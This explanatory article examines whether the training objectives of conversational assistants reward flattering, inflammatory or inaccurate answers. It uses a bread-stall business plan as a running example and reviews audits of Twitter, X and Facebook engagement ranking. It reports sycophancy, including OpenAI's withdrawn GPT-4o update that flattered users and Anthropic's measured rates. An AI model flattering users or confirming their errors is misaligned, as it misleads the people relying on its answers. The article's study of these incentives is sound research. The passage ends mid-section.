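# Do the Objectives of Conversational Assistants Reward Flattering, Inflammatory or Inaccurate Answers?

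## What would it mean for an objective to favour flattering or inflammatory answers?

A conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. The developer then trains the model further so that its continuations are good answers. This training requires a numerical measure of how good an answer is, called the objective. For many assistants, the objective depends partly on which answers people like.

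Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Many feeds use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share, linger or otherwise react. Critics suspect that this favours angry and divisive posts, and researchers have audited feeds to find out. Similarly, an objective based on people's approval might favour assistant answers that flatter the user, stir up hostility or get the facts wrong.

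An objective favours a trait when it scores answers with the trait higher than otherwise alike answers without it, even if nobody at the company developing the assistant wants the trait. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users, and conceded in a statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that even desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects.

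### How a feed ranks posts

When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the core calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Machine-learned models estimate the probability that a given user will react to a given post in each of several ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and places posts with higher totals higher in the feed:

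score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ might be the chance that this user likes the post and p₂ the chance that she replies, while w₁ and w₂ are the weights the company has chosen for a like and a reply. Reactions that signal displeasure carry negative weights. X (Twitter until July 2023) still describes its score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

The company changes the weights often. In the March 2023 version, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. X published a new set in August 2026, and Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to the moderators. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities,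 not counts of past likes or reports, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their tiny probability needs a large weight to make any difference.

Three of the August weights, combined with invented probabilities, show how a hostile post could rank higher under such a sum. Suppose a user might see a photograph of a new cycle lane or a post calling cyclists a plague on the town. For the photograph, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.08. The hostile post has only a 4% chance of a like, but a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so its score is 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.117, or about 0.15. It ranks first, although no term in the sum measures anger. If its chance of a report doubles to 0.1%, however, its score drops to about 0.04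 and the photograph ranks first. The published weights are therefore not enough to determine whether a feed favours hostility. That requires comparing the posts it selects with those in a baseline feed, which lacks the objective under test.

The ranking rule rests on the assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter's feed, describes such algorithms as serving revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour such as clicking or returning. These can differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. A cyclist who replies to the hostile post has revealed a preference for more posts like it, but he might still answer "no" if a survey asked whether he wanted to see them.

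### How a developer makes an assistant

A user who wants to open a bread stall pastes her business plan into an assistant and asks, "What do you think?" The plan assumes sales of 60 loaves a day at $5 each, 25 days a month. It puts monthly revenue at $9,500 and costs at $8,200, for a profit of $1,300. But 60 × 5 × 25 is 7,500, so the stall would lose $700 a month. The assistant could praise the plan as thorough and realistic, or it could tell her that the revenue figure is $2,000 too high and that the stall would lose money at these prices. Every stage of the assistant's development could favour the praise over the correction.

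**Pretraining.** The developer first trains a model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. This objective does not depend on whether users approve of an answer. But the model learns to give the kinds of replies that are common in its training text, so if people online tend to encourage strangers who share hopeful plans, the model is likely to praise such plans before anyone has rated its answers.

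Next, in **supervised fine-tuning**, the model learns to imitate examples of ideal responses. At OpenAI, humans or existing models write these examples, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of how it updates ChatGPT. If the writers habitually open with a compliment and do not check sums, the new model will tend to do the same. An older model that overpraises can pass the habit on this way.

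**Preference data.** The developer then collects judgments from people or models about which of two or more answers is better. A rater who multiplies 60 by 5 by 25 will probably choose the correction. A rater who skims may choose the warm, confident answer over the discouraging one. Over thousands of comparisons, such choices can produce a preference margin, which is how much more often chosen answers have a trait, such as agreement, than rejected answers do.

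**The reward model or automated judge.** Training calls for far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from the preference data to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as a starting point:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

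The left side is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of 1 point for A gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 points to both does not change the chance.

To train the reward model, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and adjusting the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the praise for the bread stall, the best-fitting scores put the praise about 0.4 points ahead. The scores don't show why the raters preferred it. They may have liked the tone or the layout, or most of them may never have checked the revenue line. The reward model then scores answers to plans that no rater has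 seen, and if it has linked agreement with approval, it may give praise extra points there too. A reward gap is the average difference in score between answers with a trait and comparable answers without it.

An automated judge, a language model that scores answers against written criteria called a rubric, can do the same job. If the rubric rewards a clear and encouraging reply but has no criterion for checking figures, the praise could still score well. Deducting points for any uncorrected error would discourage the praise, provided the judge can do the multiplication.

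In **preference optimisation**, the assistant writes answers, the reward model or judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. In the standard form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training optimises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a setting controls the weight of that penalty. Another method leaves the model unchanged, draws several answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest score. This method is the closest to a feed because it ranks finished items, whereas training changes what the model writes. If the praise outscores the correction, either method can give the bread-stall owner more praise than the starting model would have. The policy shift is the change in how often a model shows a trait after training on an objective.

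**The release test.** Before releasing a new version to everyone, the developer can test it against the old one in a live comparison called an A/B test. OpenAI tries a candidate on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Usage patterns are revealed preferences, as clicks on a feed are. A user who has just heard that her plan is excellent may be more likely to press thumbs-up and come back the next day than one who has just learned that her stall loses money. A version that praises more can therefore win the test even if nobody used those reactions to train it, so the choice between versions is also an objective. Earlier checks, including automated evaluations and hands-on testing by experts, can stop such a version if somebody has thought to look for flattery.

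### Sycophantic, inflammatory and inaccurate answers

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it; flattery is the form that uses praise. Calling a plan for a bread stall "thorough and realistic" would be fair if its sums were right. Shapira and colleagues give "confirming a mistaken calculation" as one example of sycophancy, and measure only how far answers endorse a user's false belief. They note that other researchers use the word more broadly, to include emotional validation or undeserved praise even where there is no factual error. The broader definition covers more of what people mean by flattery, but applying it requires a judgement about, for example, how much praise a poem deserves. Researchers therefore often measure inappropriate agreement, in which an answer endorses, or fails to challenge, a claim that needs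 correction or qualification.

Some wrong answers only look like sycophancy. An assistant may accept the $9,500 because it cannot multiply, and would have made the same mistake even if the user had shown no hopes for her stall. Shapira and colleagues set such competency failures aside. One can check for them by giving the assistant the calculation without the plan. If it answers 7,500 but accepts 9,500 in the plan, poor arithmetic does not explain its answer.

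An inflammatory answer expresses or stirs up anger or hostility, especially towards a group. Milli and colleagues measured something close to this in tweets by asking readers how angry the author sounded, how angry the tweet made them feel and, for political tweets, whether the author was expressing animosity towards the other political side. Distinguishing the author's anger from the reader's is useful because a sober account of a massacre will anger most readers. An inaccurate answer states something false, whatever its tone.

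Each of the three can occur without the others:

- *Sycophantic only.* The assistant tells the bread-stall owner, "You have clearly put a lot of work into this, and people do love fresh bread." Both statements may well be true. The answer still leaves her $700 a month short of breaking even without a word of warning.
- *Inflammatory only.* A user with no declared opinion asks how much rents rose in his city last year. The assistant gives the correct figure and adds that landlords are vermin.
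- *Inaccurate only.* Asked for the boiling point of ethanol, the assistant says 68°C. The right figure is about 78°C, but the user had suggested no number and the answer insults nobody.

The three traits can also occur together. If the bread-stall owner blames immigrants for the failure of her last shop and the assistant eagerly agrees, the answer is sycophantic and inflammatory, and very likely inaccurate too. An audit that gave the answer a single score for badness would not show which of the three traits the objective had favoured.

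### Behaviour and incentive

An assistant can flatter people even if its objective doesn't reward flattery. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. These figures measure behaviour, which could come from a reward that favours agreement. It could also come from the pretraining text or the example answers, and later training may have reduced it without removing it. Identifying the incentive requires looking at the scores the objective gives to answers, or comparing the model with a baseline that never trained on that objective.

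The reverse also happens: an incentive can exist and leave no mark on behaviour, because other incentives outweigh it. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, covering among other things whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and says that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the result. Suppose that a developer simply adds two of them together, one for correctness and one for user approval, and that the two answers to the bread-stall owner receive these invented scores:

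| Answer | Correctness | User approval | Total with equal weights | Total with approval counted twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Correction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The approval signal favours the praise whatever its weight. With equal weights, the objective still favours the correction, and a test of the finished assistant would reveal no problem. Doubling the weight on approval makes the objective favour the praise, although the users and the answers have not changed. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. It believed that its changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened a primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

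## How did audits test whether engagement ranking favours divisive posts?

Much of the early evidence against engagement-based ranking was correlational. Emotional tweets, and tweets that attack the other political side, tend to attract more likes and shares than calm ones. But a user who follows angry commentators will see angry posts in any feed, even one that lists posts chronologically. Researchers studying YouTube had already faced this problem. Many people suspected that its recommendations led viewers to extreme channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through links on other websites or their own subscriptions.

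Milli and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of users' own choices. They collected their data in February 2023 and published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025. They preregistered the audit, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they could not select favourable results unnoticed. Pandey and Milli, two of the team, note that the audit did not need Twitter's collaboration.

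### Two timelines for each user

The participants came from CloudResearch Connect, a website where people do online tasks for pay. They had to be adults in the United States who used Chrome, visited Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the top tweets from their personalised Twitter timeline. An overlay hid the page so that participants didn't see the tweets before the survey. At the same time, the researchers asked Twitter's data service for the latest tweets from the accounts that the participant followed. The baseline was this reverse-chronological timeline, which users could also switch to on Twitter.

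The researchers kept the first ten tweets from each timeline, excluding advertisements. On average, between two and three of the ten appeared in both timelines, and the participant rated those only once. The survey mixed the two sets in random order so that any boredom or irritation partway through would affect the ratings of both timelines equally.

For every tweet, Milli and colleagues asked about sadness, anxiety and happiness as well as anger, both the author's and the participant's own. The answers ran from "not at all" (0) to "extremely" (4). If the participant judged the tweet to be political, further questions followed:

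- How does the tweet lean, from far left to far right? The researchers defined partisanship as the distance from "moderate", so a tweet on the far left and a tweet on the far right both score 2.
- Does a left-leaning tweet express anger, frustration or hostility towards people on the right, or a right-leaning tweet towards people on the left? A "yes" counts as out-group animosity.
- Does the tweet make you feel better or worse about people on the left, and about people on the right?

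The last question about each tweet, political or not, was whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The possible answers were "yes", "indifferent" and "no".

The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. It included two decoy tweets with an obvious political leaning, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who misjudged them. People could take part once in each of four short waves, and 806 people completed 1,730 usable surveys.

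To calculate an effect, the researchers compared each user with himself or herself:

effect = average of (Eᵤ − Cᵤ) over all users ÷ SD of Cᵤ

Here Eᵤ is the average rating that user u gave to tweets in the engagement timeline, and Cᵤ is the same user's average for the chronological timeline. A harsh rater is harsh on both, so the harshness largely cancels out. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much chronological timelines differ between users. For anger, the average gap was 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 4 and the SD was about 0.40 points, which gives an effect of 0.47 SD.

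### What the engagement timeline changed

The table shows the main effects of Twitter's own ranking. The last column is for an alternative ranking that the researchers later built from the survey answers.

| Difference from the chronological timeline, in SD | Engagement timeline | Stated-preference timeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 | +0.21 |
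| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Reader's feeling towards the out-group | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | +0.44 |

Participants saw at least slight anger in 18% of the tweets in their chronological timelines and 26% of those in their engagement timelines. Anger was common in political tweets even in the chronological timelines, where participants saw it in 52% of them, compared with 62% in the engagement timelines. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side was 37% in the chronological timelines and 44% in the engagement timelines.

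Sadness and anxiety in tweets also rose, by 0.22 and 0.23 SD, while expressed happiness barely changed. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement timeline to make readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that companies keep the versions that bring users back, and that a pleasant feed should do so. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The prediction was the only one of the five main hypotheses to fail.

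The researchers tested 26 outcomes, so chance alone would be expected to produce one or two results that pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Every result that passed it remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The engagement timeline contained about as many political tweets as the chronological one, but the political tweets themselves differed. The data therefore do not support the explanation that the algorithm made timelines angrier simply by showing more politics. The algorithm also did not limit users to tweets from their own side. Among left-leaning users, tweets from the right made up 8% of the political tweets in the chronological timeline and 16% in the engagement timeline. Among right-leaning users, the share from the left was 21% in both. Seeing more of the other side can still lower a user's opinion of it if the extra tweets are hostile or if her own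 side is mocking them.

The effect on opinions of the other side was modest. After reading a political tweet from the engagement timeline, people reported feeling the same as before about the other side in 59% of cases, compared with 64% for the chronological timeline. People reported these reactions straight after reading single tweets, so the results don't measure how attitudes change over weeks or months.

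### Why the audit asked users what they wanted

Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological timeline controls for whom a user follows. Suppose a cyclist follows a local campaigner who posts twenty route maps and two tirades against drivers every week. If the ranking puts the tirades at the top of her feed, she will see more anger than in the chronological timeline, even though she follows the same accounts.

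But perhaps the cyclist loves the tirades and finds the maps dull. Twitter gave her no way to follow only someone's tirades, so the algorithm may have picked the tweets she would have picked herself, and the extra anger may reflect her taste. Comparing the two timelines cannot rule this out, however large the difference between them, so the survey ended its questions about each tweet by asking about the reader's own preference.

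Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement timeline than with the chronological one, so they had a revealed preference for it. In the survey, participants valued its tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 SD, and valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. They did not want to see 22% of the political tweets in the engagement timeline, compared with 16% in the chronological one. If revealed preferences were a good guide to stated ones, the survey should have shown a clear preference for the engagement timeline.

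This is good evidence that the algorithm did more than show users what they would have chosen on reflection. It is weaker evidence that users disliked what they got, since they still answered "yes" to 56% of the engagement timeline's political tweets, only four percentage points fewer than for the chronological timeline. People may also say in a survey that they don't want to see quarrels because that is the respectable answer, and then read them anyway. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may be a poor guide to behaviour and that being surveyed may affect what people say they prefer.

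### Ranking by stated preference

The researchers used the same answers to construct a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a participant had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random, formed the stated-preference timeline. This analysis was exploratory because the preregistration did not cover it, and no user scrolled through such a feed.

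The new timeline showed much less anger and out-group animosity than Twitter's, and only slightly more than the chronological baseline. Readers were also much happier with its tweets, but this is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had selected tweets that those same readers had just said they wanted.

Most of the drop in animosity came from removing hostility towards the reader's own side, because people said they didn't want to see tweets attacking their side but still wanted to see tweets attacking the other. The share of political tweets hostile to the reader's out-group barely changed, at 34% in the engagement timeline and 33% in the stated-preference timeline. The stated-preference timeline also left out many other tweets from political opponents. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the stated-preference timeline and Twitter's engagement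 timeline.

Milli and colleagues then changed the formula slightly, subtracting half a point from any tweet that expressed out-group animosity. The scores are a whole point apart, so the penalty only changes the order of tweets that the user wants equally. If a driver says "yes" to the attack on cyclists, its score falls from 1 to 0.5, which puts it below every peaceful tweet he wants and above every tweet to which he is indifferent. The new ranking matched users' stated preferences as well as before, but the share of political tweets that were hostile to the reader's out-group fell from 33% to 17%. Overall animosity dropped to 0.25 SD below the chronological baseline. It seems that many people accept hostility towards their opponents but don't particularly need it, since there were enough peaceful tweets that they wanted just as much.

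These results came from choosing ten tweets from a pool of about twenty, roughly half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. A platform chooses from a far larger pool. It might find civil tweets from political opponents that users would be glad to see but that were too rare among these twenty to affect the results. It could also fill the entire feed with attacks on the other side for users who want them. The experiment does not show which would happen.

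### Can the ratings be trusted?

A left-leaning reader may see rage in a conservative's tweet where another conservative sees mild annoyance. Since most participants leaned left, and the engagement timeline showed left-leaning users more tweets from the right, this bias could have produced some of the extra anger by itself.

As a check, the researchers used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, to answer the same questions about the text of all 28,301 distinct tweets in the study. It produced usable labels for 24,998 of them. The labels covered only the author's emotions, the tweet's political leaning and any hostility towards the left or right. GPT-4 could not determine how participants felt or what they wanted to see, so those results rest only on the participants' own answers.

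GPT-4's labels led to the same conclusions. They showed increases of 0.55 SD in anger, 0.19 SD in partisanship and 0.25 SD in out-group animosity. For anger in political tweets, the gap between the timelines was wider than in the participants' ratings, at 0.46 points on the five-step scale against 0.30. GPT-4's labels also showed slightly less happiness in the engagement timeline, while the participants' ratings showed no change. GPT-4 was not given pictures, videos or linked pages, and it has its own biases. But it was not involved in the participants' political disputes, so if those had created the effect, its labels should have shown a smaller one.

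### What the comparison leaves open

The participants were younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a large American election survey from 2020. About 53% were between 18 and 34 years old, against 33% in that survey, and 56% were Democrats, against 43%. Only 188 of the 806 participants leaned right. The main political effects held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, except that the improvement in people's view of their own side was not significant among those on the left. All participants also used a desktop browser and were willing to install a browser extension in return for $10.

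The two timelines differed in more than ranking by predicted engagement, which complicates the comparison. The typical tweet in the engagement timeline was about 15 hours old and had 744 likes, while the typical tweet in the chronological timeline was an hour and a half old and had 39. The engagement timeline also contained more tweets from accounts that the participant did not follow.

A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, so it is not a neutral sample of what people post. The news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the participants' chronological timelines and only 14 times in their engagement timelines. News agencies tend to write flat headlines, so replacing them with almost anything livelier would probably raise the measured anger. The chronological timeline is still a sensible baseline, because it is simple and users could choose it.

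Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 151 times in the chronological timelines and 1,387 times in the engagement timelines, a gain of 1,236. No other account gained more than 144. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his reach, which Musk denied. Milli and colleagues say only that their data seem to show abnormal amplification. If the allegation was right, participants saw some tweets because of an instruction from the owner that had little to do with predicted clicks. The audit measured the effect of Twitter's whole system during those two weeks. Engagement-based ranking is the most plausible explanation for the anger, but the design could not isolate its effect from that of the system's other parts.

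The comparison may also understate the effect. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and writers learn what kind of tweet does well. Over the years, both habits would make the chronological timeline more like the algorithmic one, so the gap between them would narrow even as the algorithm's influence grew. A snapshot cannot measure this change, and it reveals little about later versions of the feed, which other researchers have had to study separately. For example, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined whether the feeds of 715 American users of X matched the users' self-stated values.

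### Toxic tweets in French feeds

In early 2023, a French team ran a crowdsourced audit of Twitter with a different baseline. Volunteers who had heard of the project through newspapers, radio and online advertising installed an extension that recorded the tweets on their screens as they used the site. In return, they received a report on the political diversity of their feeds. The main analysis covered 463 people. The team also collected what the accounts they followed had published, whether or not Twitter had shown it to them, and compared the two sets over periods of about two weeks:

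amplification = (share of tweets with a trait in the timeline ÷ share with that trait among all tweets published by followed accounts) − 1

An amplification of 0% means that the algorithm showed a type of tweet in proportion to its number. The team used a language model to identify toxic tweets, those with insults, threats or obscenities. About 2.2% of the tweets from followed accounts were toxic, and the algorithm amplified them by 49%, with a margin of error from 38% to 61%. Toxic tweets would therefore have made up a little over 3% of what a typical volunteer saw from these accounts. The algorithm amplified tweets with a negative tone by about 6% and reduced neutral ones by about 9%.

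This audit excludes tweets from strangers, so unfamiliar accounts in the feed cannot explain its result, though they might explain part of the American one. It also recorded what people actually scrolled past. However, the volunteers selected themselves, nobody asked them whether they wanted the toxic tweets, and toxicity is not the same as political hostility. A measure of toxicity would count a tweet that swears at a referee but could miss a polite one that expresses contempt for half the electorate. Still, two teams in different countries, using different measures, found a tilt in the same direction, which is more persuasive than either result alone.

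In the French data, toxic tweets drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, which fits the idea that the algorithm promoted them because people reacted to them. But amplification rose with a tweet's reply rate only up to a point, and tweets with the highest reply rates were almost absent from the timelines. The team suspected that this was because Twitter favoured newer tweets.

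### Unreliable sources

Neither audit measured whether the tweets were true. An observational study of Twitter from January 2023 came closer by using credibility ratings of websites to sort tweets that contained links. Among about 2.7 million English-language tweets on Covid-19 and climate change, it found 87,769 that linked to low-credibility sites and 187,643 that linked to high-credibility ones. The outcome it measured was impressions, the number of times people had seen a tweet.

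A tweet from a famous account gets more views whatever it links to, so the study compared tweets with similar engagement from accounts with similar numbers of followers. It sorted the tweets into 16 groups, using four bands of follower count and four of engagement, and drew 1,000 random samples within these groups. On average, tweets with low-credibility links had 19% more impressions than the others in the Covid-19 data and 96% more in the climate data. Most of the difference came from a single group, the tweets with the most engagement from the accounts with the most followers. In the other groups, there was little sign that tweets with low-credibility links got more impressions.

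This concentration makes the result hard to interpret. The top band has no upper limit, so it can include accounts with a hundred thousand followers and accounts with ten million. The bands may therefore have been too coarse to remove the advantage of the biggest accounts. Controlling for engagement also removes much of the effect that an audit of the objective should measure. If unreliable stories provoke more replies and the algorithm rewards replies, the extra views are part of that effect. The study also had no baseline feed, so it cannot show how many people would have seen the same tweets in chronological order.

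Source reliability is a rough proxy for accuracy, because both reliable and unreliable newspapers can publish true or false stories. The low-credibility tweet with the most impressions in the top group linked to a Daily Mail story claiming that a British army unit had secretly monitored critics of the government's lockdown policies. The study counted the tweet as low-credibility because of the newspaper's rating, without checking the story. The evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured inaccurate posts in early 2023 is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it favoured angry ones.

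## Do the feed findings hold up, and do they show harm to users?

The conclusion that engagement-based ranking turns citizens against one another, which people often draw from the Twitter audits, combines three claims that each need a different kind of study. The first is that the algorithm shows people more divisive posts. Researchers can test this by comparing its feed with a baseline, as Milli and colleagues did when they found more anger and out-group animosity in the engagement timeline. The second is that the engagement objective causes the difference. Testing this requires changing the objective while leaving the rest of the system alone, which outsiders cannot do on a live platform. The third is that the feed changes its users. To test this, researchers have to assign people to different feeds at random and later measure their attitudes or behaviour. The first claim could be true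 without the other two, since an algorithm could show more angry posts because its owner likes them, or show them to people who are unaffected.

### Divisive posts in other feeds

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. It moved consenting users of both platforms from the default algorithm to a reverse-chronological feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content, which fits the results from Twitter. But on both platforms it contained more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's algorithm therefore increased uncivil content and reduced content from untrustworthy sources, relative to chronological order,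 so evidence about one cannot be used as evidence about the other.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that users would see under the chronological and algorithmic settings in the summer of 2023. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. The study did not measure anger, but showing fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists could well make a feed angrier.

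The results of such comparisons depend on the account used. Many researchers use automated test accounts, which follow a chosen set of people and record what the platform shows. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined this method in 2024 and found that its results vary with the length of the session and the number of accounts followed. An account that follows 20 people and scrolls for an hour may see nearly everything they post, so the algorithm filters out little. An account that follows 2,000 people and reads ten posts sees a heavily selected sample. The same algorithm could therefore seem harmless in one test and alarming in the other. Milli and colleagues used real people's accounts, so they didn't have to invent browsing habits, but their figures still cover only the top ten tweets.

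Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues provided some of the evidence that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links. They followed the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and reported in 2023 that a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels. People who did not subscribe to these channels rarely saw recommendations for them. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote fewer such videos, so the results may not apply to earlier years.

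Users' own choices are a weaker explanation for the results of the Twitter audits, because those audits compared the feed with posts from accounts that the user followed. Subscriptions are also an imperfect measure of what viewers would seek out on their own, since a viewer may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube once recommended it.

### Changing the objective

One possible link between engagement and divisive posts is the weight that X gives to replies. Epstein and colleagues correlated the values that participants reported in autumn 2024 with those that a language model detected in posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (0.30), but posts that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them slightly (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched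 their values. The match was weaker for posts they replied to, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). An algorithm that gives replies a heavy weight could therefore learn to show people more posts that they argue with.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The analysis of users' own behaviour used 961 reactions from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of reactions, which would be about 65 in a set of that size. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

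X may have run something close to such an experiment. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to the findings in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He called the prediction of replies the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into reacting. He said that X multiplied this prediction by 15 for posts by friends in July 2026, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the objective caused much of the ragebait. But this is an insider's claim on social media, not a published experiment. Bier also said that the algorithm no longer favours replies, although in the weights X published in August, a reply still counts ten times as much as a like.

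Facebook made a similar change, according to internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen and reported by the Washington Post in October 2021. In 2017 the company began counting an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero for the angry face in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

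This is better evidence about inaccuracy than the Twitter studies provide, because Facebook changed the objective and looked at what happened. But outsiders cannot check how it measured misinformation. The change may also help explain why Guess and colleagues, who studied the feed in the following months, found that the algorithm reduced how much users saw from untrustworthy sources.

Independent researchers can vary an objective freely only on a platform of their own. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a simple one. Each participant saw ten news stories about the same event, clicked on one, read it and said whether they would like or share it on social media. The stories came from outlets across the political spectrum, and the topics were gender policies, vaccination,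 immigration and climate change. After each visit, the system updated the popularity of the chosen story, which determined its position for later visitors:

points for the chosen story = 1 + (η × h)

Here h is 1 if the reader liked or shared the story and 0 otherwise, and η (eta) is the reward for a like or share. A second setting, λ (lambda), controlled personalisation. With λ at 0, everybody saw the same ranking. With λ at 1, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers had separate rankings, and a reader's choice counted only in their own group's ranking.

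The experiment had 1,534 participants and compared two ways of ranking stories. The baseline set λ and η to 0, so it ranked stories by clicks alone. The second ranking set λ to 1 and η to 100, so a click followed by a share earned 101 points instead of 1. Under the second ranking, left-leaning and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme stories from their own side than under the baseline, and 15–20% less often on centrist stories. Among all users, clicks on stories that matched the reader's position rose by 13%.

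An earlier test with 432 people suggests how this happened. Readers with strong views liked or shared about half of the stories they opened, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists. With η at 100, the average click by a reader with strong views was therefore worth about 50 points, while a moderate's was worth between 31 and 41. People also preferred stories from their own side and clicked slightly more often on stories near the top. Stories chosen by readers with strong views therefore moved up the list, where readers with similar but more moderate views were more likely to click on them. In the ranking for right-leaning readers, the most right-wing stories had an average position of 3.2, compared with 7.7 in the shared ranking.

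The experiment shows that changing a ranking rule can increase partisan reading even when the stories and the pool of readers stay the same. D'Ignazi and colleagues changed personalisation and the reward for engagement at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from the reward. Their computer simulations varied the two separately. Both had an effect, but personalisation had the stronger one on the gap between left and right. The baseline also used clicks, which are a form of engagement. "Extreme" referred to the outlet's political position, so a calm report from a strongly partisan website would count as extreme.

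The 20% figure comes from only three separate runs of each ranking for each topic. Clicks within a run depend on one another because early choices affect what later readers see. The statistical results held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three runs were too few for a test that treated each run as a single observation.

### Effects on political attitudes

Experiments on users often measure affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other political party. Researchers use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100 degrees. Guess and colleagues found that three months of a chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarisation, polarisation over political issues or political knowledge, even though people spent much less time on the platforms. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent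 but not polarizing* (2023), a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the number of posts people saw from politically like-minded sources and also found no effect on polarisation. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues compared slanted and balanced video recommendations in three experiments on gun policy and the minimum wage.

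These results are evidence against large, rapid effects. But most participants in the Meta experiments had presumably used the algorithmic feed for years, and its effects may persist after people stop using it. Gauthier and colleagues could test this because some users of X had already chosen the chronological feed. They paid users to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. The table compares people who switched feeds with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

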